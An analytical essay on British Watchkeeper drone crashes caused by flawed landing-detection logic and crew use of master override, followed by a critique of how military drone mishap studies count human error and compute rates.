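On 16 October 2014 a civilian crew was flying Watchkeeper WK031 from West Wales Airport. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* identifies their employer as UAV Tactical Systems, a joint venture of Thales and Elbit. Thunderstorms were approaching, so the crew decided to end the flight after 90 minutes.

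According to FlightGlobal, the crew expected the wet runway to interfere with the laser altimeters. The computer normally aborts a landing if it detects a height discrepancy, so they selected an override for that condition. They also selected "master override", which blocks every automatic abort and leaves the crew's abort button as the only way to abort.

The runway disrupted the laser altimeters' readings. When the two altimeters disagree late in an approach made under master override, the computer stops using them and relies on satellite positioning. Because satellite positioning measures height less precisely, the specification had the ground touch window open at 20 metres instead of 1. This made the system more likely to register a real landing, but also gave it much more time to register a false one. A gust then moved the aircraft enough to pass the touch test.

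WK031 pitched down when it was 10 to 15 feet above the runway and was damaged beyond repair. The system had reported a landing to the crew, who learned of the crash only from a call on the control tower's radio frequency.

### WK006, November 2015

The second aircraft, WK006, belonged to the Royal Artillery and crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015. The cloud base was below 100 feet. The radar equipment that normally guides the landing had failed, so the aircraft was using satellite positioning.

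This time the window opened at the connect point, where the landing phase begins. The computer switched on the laser altimeters there, at a height of about 110 metres, to test them. Their Finnish manufacturer, Noptel, gave their effective range as 1 to 50 metres and their maximum as 80. The ground was therefore out of range, and any reading was likely to come from something nearer. On 2 November both lasers reflected off the same cloud just below the aircraft, so having two altimeters did not help.

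The computer had two other sources of height data, satellite positioning and air pressure, but did not compare the laser readings with either at that point. It also had a check for flying too close to the ground, but that check used the lasers too and produced false warnings in cloud, so the crew's reference cards included an instruction to override it. The panel pointed out that without the override, the check would have aborted the approach.

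As a final safeguard, the computer aborted the landing if the aircraft had not started rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the window's opening. It aborted the first two approaches for this reason, although on the second it had also registered a touch and a bounce. Each time, the crew saw the caution "land status timeout". They talked to the authorising officer, who had approved the flight, and selected master override for the third attempt.

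| Seconds after the connect point | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 362 feet | The lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the window opens |
| 1.2 | | The aircraft pitches down towards its glide path; the computer registers a touch, then a bounce |
| 2.8 | | The time limit expires, but master override blocks the abort |
| 3.5 | 325 feet | The computer registers the aircraft as on the ground |
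| 39.5 | 136 feet | The computer rejects both laser altimeters as unreliable |
| 60.3 | 23 feet | The aircraft reaches the point where its final landing manoeuvre begins |
| 60.6 | | The tail surfaces push the nose down |
| 62 | 0 | The aircraft hits the runway at 35 degrees nose down |

The aircraft had been too high at the connect point, so it dropped its nose at up to 12 degrees per second to reach the correct path. This reduced its apparent weight, but the nose dropped fast enough to pass the touch test.

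For the next 57 seconds WK006 flew a normal approach with its status set to "on ground". The status had no effect until the aircraft reached 7 metres, where the computer was due to start the landing flare. Because the status was "on ground", the computer skipped the flare and began pressing down the nose wheel.

At 39.5 seconds, 21 seconds before the dive, the computer determined that the lasers were wrong. It stopped using their readings but kept the landing status that those readings had made possible. Nothing in the published logic required it to recheck that status.

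The crew could have aborted manually during those 57 seconds, which would have reset the status to "in air", but they had no obvious reason to. A message about a bounce had appeared briefly, along with the same timeout caution as before, and they had selected master override to get past that caution. Like the technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine, they could not see what was going wrong.

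### Where the panel put the override

The panel named three causal factors: the use of the laser reading at the connect point, the cloud there, and flawed software logic. It listed 11 contributory factors, including the selection of master override and the decision-making that led to it.

A but-for test would not produce that ranking, because the crew's choice to use the override was as necessary to this crash as the software was. Two approaches in the same cloud had just ended in automatic aborts, and the third would almost certainly have done the same without the override. The panel's definition required that a factor "led directly to the accident", so the panel could treat the software as closer to the event than the people.

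The investigators had grounds to criticise the crew. Thales advised using master override when going around again would increase the risk to life. WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had been flying for less than five, so the crew could have waited for better weather or asked for help. The captain felt pressure to land before the crew's permitted duty hours ran out, despite knowing that plenty of time remained. The crew also thought air traffic control was becoming irritated, but the recordings did not support this.

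The authorising officer, a UAV Tactical Systems employee with 435 hours on the aircraft, did not put on a headset and so could not discuss the problem fully. The panel found that the officer had no specific training for the role. It also found inconsistent procedures in the aircraft's documents, which contained little about how the landing phase worked.

An American board president who judged by expected conduct, as boards seem to have done in the Reaper cases, might have ranked a premature override as the main cause. The British ranking is more useful for preventing another crash, because stricter rules on the override would have protected only some aircraft. An aircraft short of fuel would still have needed the override, and the same software logic could then have crashed it.

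### Designed, intended and fit for purpose

The WK031 inquiry concluded that the flight computer had functioned "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, agreed but preferred plainer wording. He wrote that the computer's logic was "not fit for purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*.

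"As designed" means that the software matched its specification, which rules out a coding error and a broken computer. "Not as intended" means that the specification itself contained the wrong rules for what its writers wanted. Garwood judged the result against the job the Army had bought the software to do.

In the WK006 records, the Defence Safety Authority printed extracts from Elbit's specification beside the logged data, so a reader can check that the software behaved as specified. The window opened when the lasers met the stated condition, the touch registered as the difference passed 7, and the timeout came after 2.8 seconds, exactly the total of the specification's figures. A programmer looking for a mistake in the code would have found none. The software was classed at the second-highest of four safety integrity levels. Stricter certification demands than expected had helped to delay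 the whole programme, but checking a program against its specification will not reveal that the specification is wrong.

The same system probably also had a more ordinary error, in which the overrides for ground proximity and altitude deviation were swapped. The problem was known and mentioned in a footnote, but the panel did not count it as a factor in the crash. The instructions already directed crews to the override that worked.

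"As designed but not as intended" is more exact than Garwood's description, and it helps engineers find the right document. But a reader could take it to mean that nobody did anything wrong. Garwood's description makes that reading harder, because someone specified the logic and someone else accepted it.

Whether software is fit for use also depends on what it is used for. Garwood said the landing system appeared to work as designed in good weather, but that the manual was wrong to call Watchkeeper an all-weather aircraft. If the Army's documents had forbidden landings with cloud at the connect point, the same code would have been adequate for that narrower use, at least with respect to this danger. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that Thales had applied such a limit to its own flights at West Wales Airport since 2013. The company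 had not told the ministry's airworthiness authority or the soldiers flying from Boscombe Down about the limit, though doing so would have required no change to the software.

### Why the flaw survived the first crash

The two crashes happened more than a year apart, and by early 2015 the people responsible had been warned about the software. The WK031 panel issued its safety advice on 10 February 2015, before its final report, and the Army resumed flying on 18 March.

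The ministry's Unmanned Air Systems Team, which managed the aircraft's airworthiness, treated the advice as a matter of capability rather than safety. According to the Defence Safety Authority, the team reasoned that an aircraft with this fault would probably crash on the runway, where it was unlikely to kill anyone, and that the weather behind the first crash was unlikely to recur. The team was probably right about the risk to life, and nobody was hurt in either crash. But the military's definition of air safety covers damage as well as injury, so a fault that could destroy an aircraft was a safety matter even if it endangered nobody.

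The second argument was weaker because it depended on the danger being limited to a particular kind of weather. The gust and the wet runway were one way to meet the software's tests for a landing, but cloud with a steep correction to the glide path was another. The first crash had shown that the software could register a landing in mid-air. The ministry could not estimate how often that would happen because nobody there had a list of all the ways it could.

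Thales suggested changes, including modifying the altimeters, fitting a physical sensor to the wheels, and removing or altering the touch test when a crew selected master override. The last change would probably have saved WK006, because its false detection of a landing became permanent only because the override was on. The company set out potential modifications in a technical note in June 2015, less than five months before the second crash, so new software might not have been ready in time. The work stalled because the ministry's team was waiting for the full inquiry report and Thales was waiting for instructions from the team.

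Two administrative gaps made it easier not to act on the safety advice. No rule required anyone to reply formally to such advice, so nobody had to record why they were not acting on it. The team also had no active independent safety adviser from the end of January until May 2015, when the advice arrived and flying resumed.

The ministry published the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) on 12 August 2016, 22 months after the crash and nine months after the next one. A thorough investigation can delay repairs if the project team waits for the report before making them.

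Garwood also blamed a lack of experience. The Army considered a Watchkeeper qualification desirable for 11 supervisory, safety and related posts, but nobody in those posts had one. On the day of the second crash, the flying supervisor was not qualified on the aircraft and had no further involvement between launch and the crash. Garwood thought the failure to understand and pass on the weather limits would have been unlikely with a crewed aircraft. He called the governance "not fit for purpose", a phrase the first report had used to describe the computer's logic.

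The WK006 panel recommended that the ministry obtain a full description of the flight control logic and search it for every way an airborne aircraft could register ground contact. This recommendation addresses the failure better than more weather restrictions would. It also shows that the ministry knew little about an aircraft it had certified in 2013.

### Two more losses in 2017

Two Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017. WK042 was lost north of West Wales Airport on 3 February, and WK043 was lost over Cardigan Bay on 24 March. Neither crash involved another false landing.

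Ripley reports in *UK safety watchdog highlights Watchkeeper UAV shortfalls* that ice in WK042's pitot head eventually disrupted the flight controls, and the aircraft stalled. A pitot head measures air pressure to work out airspeed, so this was another case of bad input data. Whether the requirements were also wrong depends on what the specification required the computer to do when its airspeed reading became implausible.

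The WK043 panel believed that a computer failure in the flight-control system had stopped a back-up component from working. This looks like the hardware category, though "computer failure" can also mean a crashed program. Watchkeeper's flight computer contains two computers, with a monitor that compares their health and selects one. Such a design protects an aircraft only while the spare works and the monitor detects faults in the computer in use.

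The Defence Safety Authority's orders for WK042 (2019) and WK043 (2019) used the same words to ask for any significant similarities to the earlier crashes but rule out further investigation of "known issues". This limit avoids paying for the same engineering work twice, but it could also discourage a panel from asking why a known issue was still there. The WK006 panel had worked under a similar limit, but its instructions separately required it to examine what had happened to the safety advice, and that is how the public learned about the stalled repairs.

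According to Ripley, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Authority, criticised both Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper works, making too little use of simulation and data, and giving its operators a disproportionate level of complexity. The first criticism matches what the WK006 panel had found. WK042 crashed only seven weeks after that panel's report came out, so Thales and the ministry had little time to act on its recommendations. Even before those recommendations, though, WK031 had shown that the aircraft could behave in ways that the people approving its flights did not expect.

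Felton's most practical point is about simulation. A simulator running the real landing logic could have simulated thousands of approaches with false laser readings, gusts and steep corrections, and recorded each time the status changed to "on ground" too early. Nobody would have had to guess in advance which combination of weather conditions would trigger the error.

### When the manufacturer investigates

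The WK006 panel could not have explained the crash without the companies' help. UAV Tactical Systems was to download the flight computer's data, and it helped the panel analyse them. The panel started from Elbit's initial analysis and checked it against the recorded events. Noptel tested the laser altimeters, and Rockwell Collins tested the navigation units it had made. Elbit owned the specification, and the panel could read it only under the supervision of Thales and UAV Tactical Systems.

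There is little sign that this softened the findings. The panel named the software logic as a causal factor, a finding the companies are unlikely to have wanted, and published enough of the specification for others to follow its reasoning. Blaming the operators would not have fully cleared the manufacturers in the first crash either, because their joint venture employed the crew.

The dependence limited the questions that the panel could answer. The panel reported having all the information it needed to understand why this aircraft crashed, but Garwood wrote that the panel never understood the software well enough to comment on whether other conditions could produce the same result. Both statements can be true because explaining one crash takes only the log and the few rules that applied that day, while identifying what else could go wrong takes the whole specification and time to work through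 it. Supervised reading is a poor way to get either. The manufacturer can do that work, but it then has to look for further faults in its own product and report them to a customer.

A company's help is also more persuasive when someone else can check it. General Atomics suggested that rough handling had damaged the control module of the Predator lost on 21 August 2017, and the board president could check that against the technician's account. There is no such witness to how code behaves, so an outside investigator needs the code, the specification or a simulator that runs the real software to check a company's claim about it.

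General Atomics also makes the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet intended to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. One crashed on 6 April 2026. According to the published explanation, the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

An aircraft's weight determines how much lift it needs, and so how fast it must fly. Its centre of gravity, the point at which it would balance, affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls. This point is the average position of everything aboard, with each item counted in proportion to its weight. Suppose an autopilot uses a weight of 3,000 kilograms and a centre of gravity 4 metres behind the nose, but these figures omit 200 kilograms of fuel 2.5 metres behind the nose. The true centre of gravity is (3,000 × 4 + 200 × 2.5) ÷ 3,200, or about 3.91 metres behind the nose. The aircraft is nearly 7 per cent heavier than the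 autopilot's figure and balances 9 centimetres further forward, so it will need more speed and a stronger nose-up command than the autopilot supplies.

The explanation identifies which quantities were wrong but not why. The input data may have been bad because someone entered the wrong load or a fuel sensor misread. The program may have implemented a correct formula incorrectly, or the formula may have been wrong for that arrangement of fuel and equipment. The computer may also have malfunctioned. "Miscalculation" suggests a fault in the program or its formula, but wrong inputs also produce a wrong result when the calculation is correct. New software would fix some of these faults, while others would require a different loading procedure or a second sensor.

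The public also lacks the evidence to settle whether a miscalculated centre of gravity caused the crash: the figures used in the calculation, the rule the autopilot was meant to apply, and any check that should have caught the result. General Atomics is best placed to supply all three, but it would benefit from an explanation that makes the fault sound narrow and easy to correct. The explanation may still be right, as a miscalculated centre of gravity is a believable cause of a crash.

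The Defence Safety Authority published the thresholds and logged values for WK006, so readers can check that the program did what Elbit's specification required. Reporting only that the flight computer wrongly registered a landing would also have been accurate, but readers could then have assumed that the cause was an easily fixed programming error.

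## What mishap statistics can and cannot show

The logged values from WK006 explain one crash, but someone choosing between better engines, more crew training and a new landing system needs to know how often each cause recurs across a fleet. Published estimates vary widely. Adams (2005) reports that the Pentagon's 2003 *UAV Reliability Study* attributed 17 per cent of drone mishaps to human error. A few years later Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributed 83 per cent of recent Predator mishaps to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Some of the gap is real, because fleets differ and the Predator and its crews changed over time, but much of it comes from what each researcher chose to count.

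### What each study counted

The Army's aeromedical laboratory produced two of the main studies. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, classified 56 accidents, and *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) covered 288 later ones. In a 2005 Air Force study, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable coded mishaps from all the American services. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) examined the Predator's Class A mishaps. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), published in *Applied Ergonomics*, drew on the databases of nine accident investigation organisations. The table also includes the Pentagon's study and the review by Williams. "FY" marks American fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar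 year.

| Study | Fleet | Years | Sample | Rule for counting a human cause | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon reliability study | US military drones | Up to 2003 | System failures, at least for the Predator | Human error as the source of a failure | 17% |
| Manning and colleagues | US Army drones | FY1995–2003 | 56 accidents, Classes A–D | Human error, alone or with other causes | 32% |
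| Williams | Five US fleets | 1986–2004 | 310 accidents, mostly Pioneer | Flight-crew or display problem, judged mainly from stated causes | 21% (Shadow) to 67% (Predator) |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | All US services | 1994–2003 | 221 mishaps | Any human factor, coded with HFACS | 60% |
| Nullmeyer and colleagues | Air Force Predators | FY1997–2006 | 30 Class A mishaps | Air Force Safety Center blamed operators | 40% of the first 15, 80% of the last 15 |
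| Feltman and colleagues | US Army drones | FY2011–15 | 288 accidents, Classes A–D | Accident report listed human error | 24% |
| Grindley and colleagues | Medium and large drones | 12 years to 2024 | 77 mishaps | Human factor among the causes, coded with HFACS | 55% |

The lowest figure for human error, the Pentagon study's 16 per cent for the Predator, may not be a share of crashes. Nullmeyer and colleagues describe it as a share of system failures, many of which an aircraft can survive. If a fleet has 100 equipment failures and 20 human errors, and 10 of each end in a crash, human error accounts for 17 per cent of the 120 failures but 50 per cent of the crashes.

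Mishap statistics are also hard to interpret when mishaps have more than one cause. Of the 221 mishaps that Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable coded, 31.7 per cent had only mechanical causes, 24.0 per cent had only human causes and 36.2 per cent had both. Investigators had found no cause of either kind in the remaining 8.1 per cent. People alone caused fewer than a quarter of the mishaps but had a part in 60 per cent, so the choice of figure can shift blame towards machines or people. Mechanical failure had a part in 68 per cent. Nullmeyer and colleagues cite the study as finding human factors in 68 per cent, so they may have used the mechanical total by mistake.

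The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on how unexplained accidents are counted. Manning and colleagues found human error in 18 of 56 Army accidents, and in 6 of those it was the only cause. But 17 of the 56 had no determined cause, in some cases because the report was still incomplete several years later. Leaving those 17 out raises the human share from 32 to 46 per cent. Neither percentage is the obvious one to quote, because 32 per cent is correct only if no unexplained accident involved human error, and 46 per cent only if human error was as common in the unexplained accidents as in the explained ones.

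A percentage may also be a share of causes rather than of accidents. Oncu and Yildiz (2014), in *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents*, counted 287 causal factors in 68 accidents, or about four per accident, and found that 65 per cent of the factors were human. A crash with one broken part, a distracted pilot, a poor briefing and an absent supervisor adds one mechanical factor and three human factors to such a count. An investigator who lists more human factors for each accident will raise the percentage without finding them in any more accidents.

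Agreement between studies can also mislead. Oncu and Yildiz describe a 2005 paper by Asim, Ehsan and Rafique that found human factors in 32 per cent of 56 accidents, the same percentage and sample size as Manning's. They also describe a 2011 paper by Nasir and Shi-Yin that found human factors in 47 per cent of Hunter accidents and 21 per cent of Shadow accidents, which matches Williams's counts exactly. Both papers appear to report the same accidents as the earlier studies. If so, they are not evidence that the original figures were right.

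### What the Army's 76 per cent refers to

In the Army review of 288 accidents, Feltman and colleagues counted 69 with human error and wrote that the other 219, or 76 per cent, were "deemed to be not due to human-factors errors". Of the reviews, this one is the most likely to give the impression that drones crash because they break. The journal version, *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents* (Kelley, Curry and Feltman, 2020), defined the term more narrowly, explaining that the review had considered only what air and ground crews contributed while operating the flights.

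The 76 per cent therefore covers every accident whose report did not list human error, including those whose cause was never established. These 219 accidents could include some caused by a badly designed display or a faulty specification, though people are responsible for both. The researchers first picked out the 69 reports that listed human error and then read their narratives for personnel factors, so the method could remove an accident from the human-error group but was unlikely to add one.

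The earlier Army sample suggests that a "not human" category can include many unexplained accidents. Manning's team found no human error in 38 accidents, but 17 of those (45 per cent) had no known cause. If the same proportion held in the later review, almost 100 of its 219 "not human" accidents would be unexplained. This is only an illustration, since reporting may have improved in between.

Equipment probably did cause many of the 219. Feltman and colleagues reported a very high level of technical failure in the Shadow, especially in its engine and control electronics, and argued that Army drones were smaller and at an earlier stage of development than the Air Force's. Their rule was also broader than Williams's in one respect. They included 10 maintenance errors among the 69 accidents, while Williams put maintenance in a separate category because it did not involve the flight crew. Excluding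 those 10 would lower the Army's human share from 24 to about 20 per cent.

### The Pioneer, counted four times

Several studies of the Pioneer, a small reconnaissance drone that the Navy and Marine Corps flew from 1985, can be compared more directly because they cover largely the same mishaps. The table shows the results of the three Navy studies, as summarised by Oncu and Yildiz, alongside Williams's count.

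| Researcher | Years | Mishaps | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Parker (1995) | 1986–93 | 170 | More than 50% |
| Seagle (1997) | FY1986–97 | 203 | 50.7% |
| Ferguson (1999) | FY1993–98 | 93 | 59.1% |
| Williams (2004) | 1986–2002 | 239 | 28% |

Williams's longer period cannot explain the difference. Seagle found human causes in 103 mishaps up to 1997. If Williams's list of 239 mishaps included all of those, the human share would be at least 43 per cent, even if no later mishap involved human error. Williams counted only 68 mishaps with human causes, so on that assumption at least 35 mishaps that Seagle put in the human group must be in another group in Williams's study, most likely aircraft failure.

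Williams worked from a Navy summary that briefly described each mishap, and placed 156 under aircraft failure, 68 under human factors, and 5 each under maintenance, enemy action and unknown. These numbers add up to 239, the total number of mishaps, so Williams seems to have assigned each mishap one cause. In the Hunter and Shadow data, by contrast, the categories add up to more than the number of accidents because some accidents had several causes. A one-line description such as "engine failed on approach, aircraft lost" is enough to identify a mechanical cause but would not show that the pilot then chose the wrong place to land.

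Ferguson's higher figure fits this explanation. Ferguson used only mishaps from 1993 onwards, when the Navy's aviation safety programme had standardised its reports, and found human causes in 55 of 93. The share of Pioneer mishaps attributed to human causes rises from 28 per cent in the brief summaries Williams used to 51 per cent in Seagle's analysis and 59 per cent in Ferguson's standardised reports. Pioneer equipment could have become more reliable by the mid-1990s, which would also have raised Ferguson's percentage, but this cannot explain the gap between Williams and Seagle.

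Even within Seagle's study, the share of mishaps with human causes depends on which causes are counted. Human causes of any kind appeared in 50.7 per cent of the mishaps, but causes involving the aircrew or their supervisors appeared in 43.3 per cent.

### What automatic landing removed and added

Williams gives two figures for aircraft failure in the Shadow. The breakdown of its 24 accidents attributes 10 (42 per cent) to aircraft failure and 6 (25 per cent) to the automatic landing system, while the report's conclusion combines them into 67 per cent. The combined figure is reasonable for comparing equipment failures with crew errors. The 42 per cent figure is more useful for deciding whether to buy a better engine, though it also includes failures in other parts of the aircraft.

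The Shadow's automated landing system makes it a useful comparison with the Hunter, which relied on runway pilots for both takeoff and landing. The share of mishaps attributed to human error was 47 per cent for the Hunter and 21 per cent for the Shadow, but these figures alone do not show that automation halved human error.

Automation did remove pilots' takeoff and landing errors as a cause of accidents. Runway pilots made landing errors in 7 of the Hunter's 32 accidents (22 per cent) and takeoff errors in another 3. The Shadow, which takes off from a launcher, had neither, but landing-system failures accounted for 25 per cent of its accidents. Trouble with landing therefore made up a similar share of both aircraft's accidents, but Williams recorded it as pilot error for the Hunter and as landing-system failure for the Shadow.

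With takeoff and landing set aside, human factors played a part in similar shares of Hunter and Shadow accidents. Without the 10 runway-pilot accidents, the Hunter had 22, of which 5 (23 per cent) involved human factors. Without the 6 landing-system failures, the Shadow had 18, of which at most 5 (28 per cent) did. These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful.

The automatic system also gave people a new task. During a landing, the Shadow's crew could not see the aircraft and received no picture from it, so the pilot relied on an observer outside to report touchdown before commanding the engine to stop. A mistaken or late report could cause an accident that a Hunter pilot, watching the wheels, would have avoided.

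These accident counts do not show whether automatic landing was safer, because Williams did not have the number of landings. If the Hunter made 5,000 landings and the Shadow 10,000, the Hunter had 1.4 landing-error accidents per thousand landings and the Shadow had 0.6 landing-system failures. If the Shadow made only 3,000, its rate was 2 per thousand and automatic landing was less safe.

Later Army data include flight hours. The figures in Feltman and colleagues give the Shadow a rate of 11.9 human-error accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, and the Hunter a rate of 12.8. The Hunter's rate rests on seven accidents, too few to distinguish it from the Shadow's. The Shadow accounted for 50 of the 69 human-error accidents mainly because it flew far more than the Army's other drones. Seven Shadow accidents came from fuelling mistakes and eleven from poor planning or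 awareness. Those eleven were often flights into high ground in Afghanistan, which an automatic landing system does not prevent.

### Findings that researchers inherited

Nearly all of these researchers worked from other people's conclusions. Williams relied on the causes stated in the reports, the opinions of safety centre staff and personal judgement. Manning and colleagues used the Army's database and warned that other researchers might assign the causes differently. None of them could interview a crew or test a part. If the original investigator never asked how long a pilot had been awake, researchers who later code the report cannot discover that fatigue was involved.

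Even a careful coder can fill in the higher levels of HFACS, such as supervision, only if an investigator collected the evidence. Agreement between two coders shows that they read the report the same way, but it is little evidence that the report was right. The statistics also reproduce any habits the investigators had. If boards tend to rank a crew's rule-breaking above a failed part as a cause, as several Reaper findings suggest, a count of named causes will reflect that preference.

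Coders do not always classify the same accident the same way. Oncu and Yildiz recoded three investigated accidents, compared their results with the existing ones, and concluded that a rater's perception can affect which categories are assigned. The choice of classification system matters too, as Manning's team found when it applied two systems to the same 18 accidents. Under the Army's own system, 11 involved "individual failure", which the Army defines as a trained soldier choosing not to follow a known standard. Under HFACS, only 2 involved violations. The Army's definition gives haste and overconfidence as examples, so it includes some conduct that would count as an error under HFACS. A reader who saw only the Army's categories could still think that most of the accidents involved soldiers knowingly breaking the rules.

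Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable found human factors in 79.1 per cent of Air Force mishaps, 62.2 per cent of Navy and Marine Corps mishaps and 39.2 per cent of Army mishaps. The depth of the original investigations, which varies with the price of the aircraft, probably explains part of this difference. For a Class A Predator mishap, Air Force specialists could choose from more than 360 human-factors elements, and rated each one they cited from 0 (present but not a factor) to 4 (causal). The Army investigated its drone losses as ground accidents, using a form with the question "Did the individual make a mistake (Y/N)?"

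Differences between the aircraft must also explain some of the gap, given how often the Shadow's engine and electronics failed. But the Pioneer comparison involved the same aircraft, and the share of mishaps attributed to human causes was still higher when reports were fuller. A low share for a cheap drone may mean that its crews made few mistakes or that investigators didn't look for them.

Detailed inquiries also list human factors that are not operators' errors, such as problems that the people who wrote the manuals or designed the consoles could have corrected. In the 30 Predator mishaps, the Air Force's specialists cited written procedures most often, and considered them causal in 5 mishaps and contributory in 6. System design came third, causal in 4 and contributory in 4.

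### A rising share and a steady rate

The Predator study is the best evidence that crews can come to cause most of a fleet's mishaps. Nullmeyer and colleagues split the 30 mishaps into halves. The Air Force Safety Center had attributed 6 of the first 15 to operators and 12 of the last 15. Two more of the last 15 involved maintainers' errors, and counting those would bring the human share to 93 per cent. A magazine reported that the rate of Predator mishaps was rising, mostly because of human error.

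The mishap rate fell even though the number of mishaps per year rose, because flying hours rose much faster, from under 3,000 in 1997 to almost 60,000 in 2006. Multiplying the overall rate by each group's share of mishaps gives separate rates for mishaps attributed to operators and for all others.

| Class A Predator mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | FY1997–2003 | FY2004–06 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 23 | About 11 |
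| Attributed to operators | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Attributed to equipment or maintenance | 13.8 | 2.2 |

The share of mishaps attributed to operators doubled because the aircraft broke down less often, while the rate of those mishaps barely changed. Nullmeyer and colleagues report that crews had meanwhile become less experienced, with at least half of new sensor operators arriving straight from basic training. Keeping the rate level with less experienced crews could count as an achievement, although training was still the most promising place to look for further improvement.

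The split between the groups is less clear than the table suggests. Four of the six early mishaps attributed to operators also had a problem with the equipment's interface among their causes, so equipment of some kind was a cause in 13 of the first 15. The Defense Science Board, an outside panel that advises the Pentagon, instead emphasized the engine and its related systems, which it wrote in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2004) had caused the vast majority of Predator losses outside combat. It added that the Pentagon had set no reliability requirement when it first bought the aircraft in 1995.

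### Which losses enter the count

Most studies include only mishaps above a certain cost, and the threshold affects which causes appear. In several Predator mishaps, the aircraft bounced on landing and damaged its landing gear and sensor ball, the turret that holds the cameras. The repair costs made these mishaps Class A. A more expensive camera could therefore raise the number of Class A landing errors even if pilots landed the same way as before.

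The Predator figures may indicate the size of this effect. Tvaryanas and Thompson, who included minor mishaps and safety incidents, found that the crew was involved in 48 of 95 events, or 51 per cent. For Class A mishaps alone, over almost the same years, the crew was involved in 18 of 30, or 60 per cent, according to the Safety Center's attributions in *Birds of Prey*.

A study of Class A mishaps can miss the loss of cheap drones. *Human Factors in U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (2006) gives the price of a Shadow as $325,000, well below the $1 million Class A threshold of the time, so the loss of one would not have been a Class A mishap on cost alone. Changes in the thresholds also make counts from different years harder to compare. At that price, a destroyed Shadow was Class B when the class started at $200,000, and became Class C once the Army raised the starting point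 to $500,000.

Combat losses are left out for a better reason, since investigators learn little about an aircraft's reliability when an enemy shoots it down. But these losses can outnumber mishaps. In April 2025 the Associated Press reported that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks, while the Air Force averages about nine Class A drone mishaps in a year. A commander planning how many Reapers to buy needs both numbers, although the mishap figure is enough for someone judging the autopilot.

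Excluding shootdowns also distorts the rate slightly, because the hours an aircraft flew before being shot down stay in the calculation, but it can no longer have a later mishap such as an engine failure. Researchers also apply the exclusion inconsistently. Williams's count of 239, for example, includes five Pioneers lost to enemy action.

### Counts without flight hours

A mishap rate is the number of mishaps divided by the hours flown, and either number can make the rate misleading. For the Pioneer, Nullmeyer and colleagues quote a rate of 334 mishaps per 100,000 hours. Williams lists 239 mishaps, and the aircraft had flown a little over 20,000 hours, so the rate would be nearly 1,200 per 100,000. The lower rate presumably leaves out minor mishaps. Comparing the higher rate with the Air Force's overall rate of just under two Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours would make the Pioneer look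 about 600 times as dangerous as an average Air Force aircraft, largely because the Pioneer figure includes minor damage and the Class A figure doesn't.

How long an aircraft type has been in service also affects these comparisons. Nullmeyer's team found that the Predator's early mishap rates followed much the same course as those of the F-16 fighter in its first years. Comparing a new drone with a fighter that engineers have improved for decades mixes the effect of removing the pilot from the cockpit with the effect of being new.

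Flight hours are also a poor measure of exposure to danger when flights differ in length. A drone that flies for 5 hours per flight lands 20,000 times in 100,000 hours, while one that flies for 20 hours lands 5,000 times. If each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of crashing on each landing, the first would have 10 landing crashes per 100,000 hours and the second 2.5. A ranking by flight hours would make the second drone look four times as safe at landing, even though the risk per landing is the same for both.

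Many widely quoted accident totals are given without flight hours. AVweb's *400 Military Drone Crashes Since 2001* reports on a *Washington Post* investigation that used over 50,000 pages of records and found more than 400 major accidents involving large American military drones. The total shows that such crashes were common, but not whether flying became safer. In the Army's review, the researchers had no flight hours for the PTDS, a tethered surveillance balloon involved in one of the 69 human-error accidents.

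Year-to-year changes should be interpreted cautiously even when the counting rule stays the same. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reports 271 Class A, B and C drone mishaps from fiscal 2011 to 2017, an average of about 39 a year. The article describes 2015, with 49 mishaps, as exceptionally bad, while 2013 had only 30. If mishaps happen independently and the underlying risk is constant, the yearly count typically varies by roughly the square root of the average, here about 6. Around 95 per cent of years should then fall between 26 and 51. Both 2013 and 2015 are within that range, so chance could account for both counts.

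Serious mishaps are rarer, and their counts vary more from year to year. Military.com's *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) cites Air Force Safety Center data showing 87 Class A drone mishaps in the decade before August 2025, including three in 2018. With an average of 8.7 a year, annual counts from 3 to 14 could, by the same reasoning, occur by chance. The Class A threshold also rose during that decade, which would have slightly lowered the later counts.

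That total came out before the Reaper loss of 31 August 2025 and the crash of the YFQ-42A in April 2026. Without flight hours, it cannot be used to calculate a mishap rate for either year. Once uncrewed jets fly regularly, a single count of "unmanned" mishaps will combine two very different kinds of aircraft, and the count could rise only because the Air Force is flying the jets more.

### Official complaints about the data

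The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety criticised the services in 2020 for recording mishaps inconsistently. In 2004, Army researchers Manning and colleagues had already found that the Army's database had no consistent names for the aircraft, some of which were entered only as "drone" or "trainer". The operator's age was missing in 21 of 56 accidents. Eleven reports listed zero hours of both duty and sleep for the operator in the previous day, which the researchers treated as invalid.

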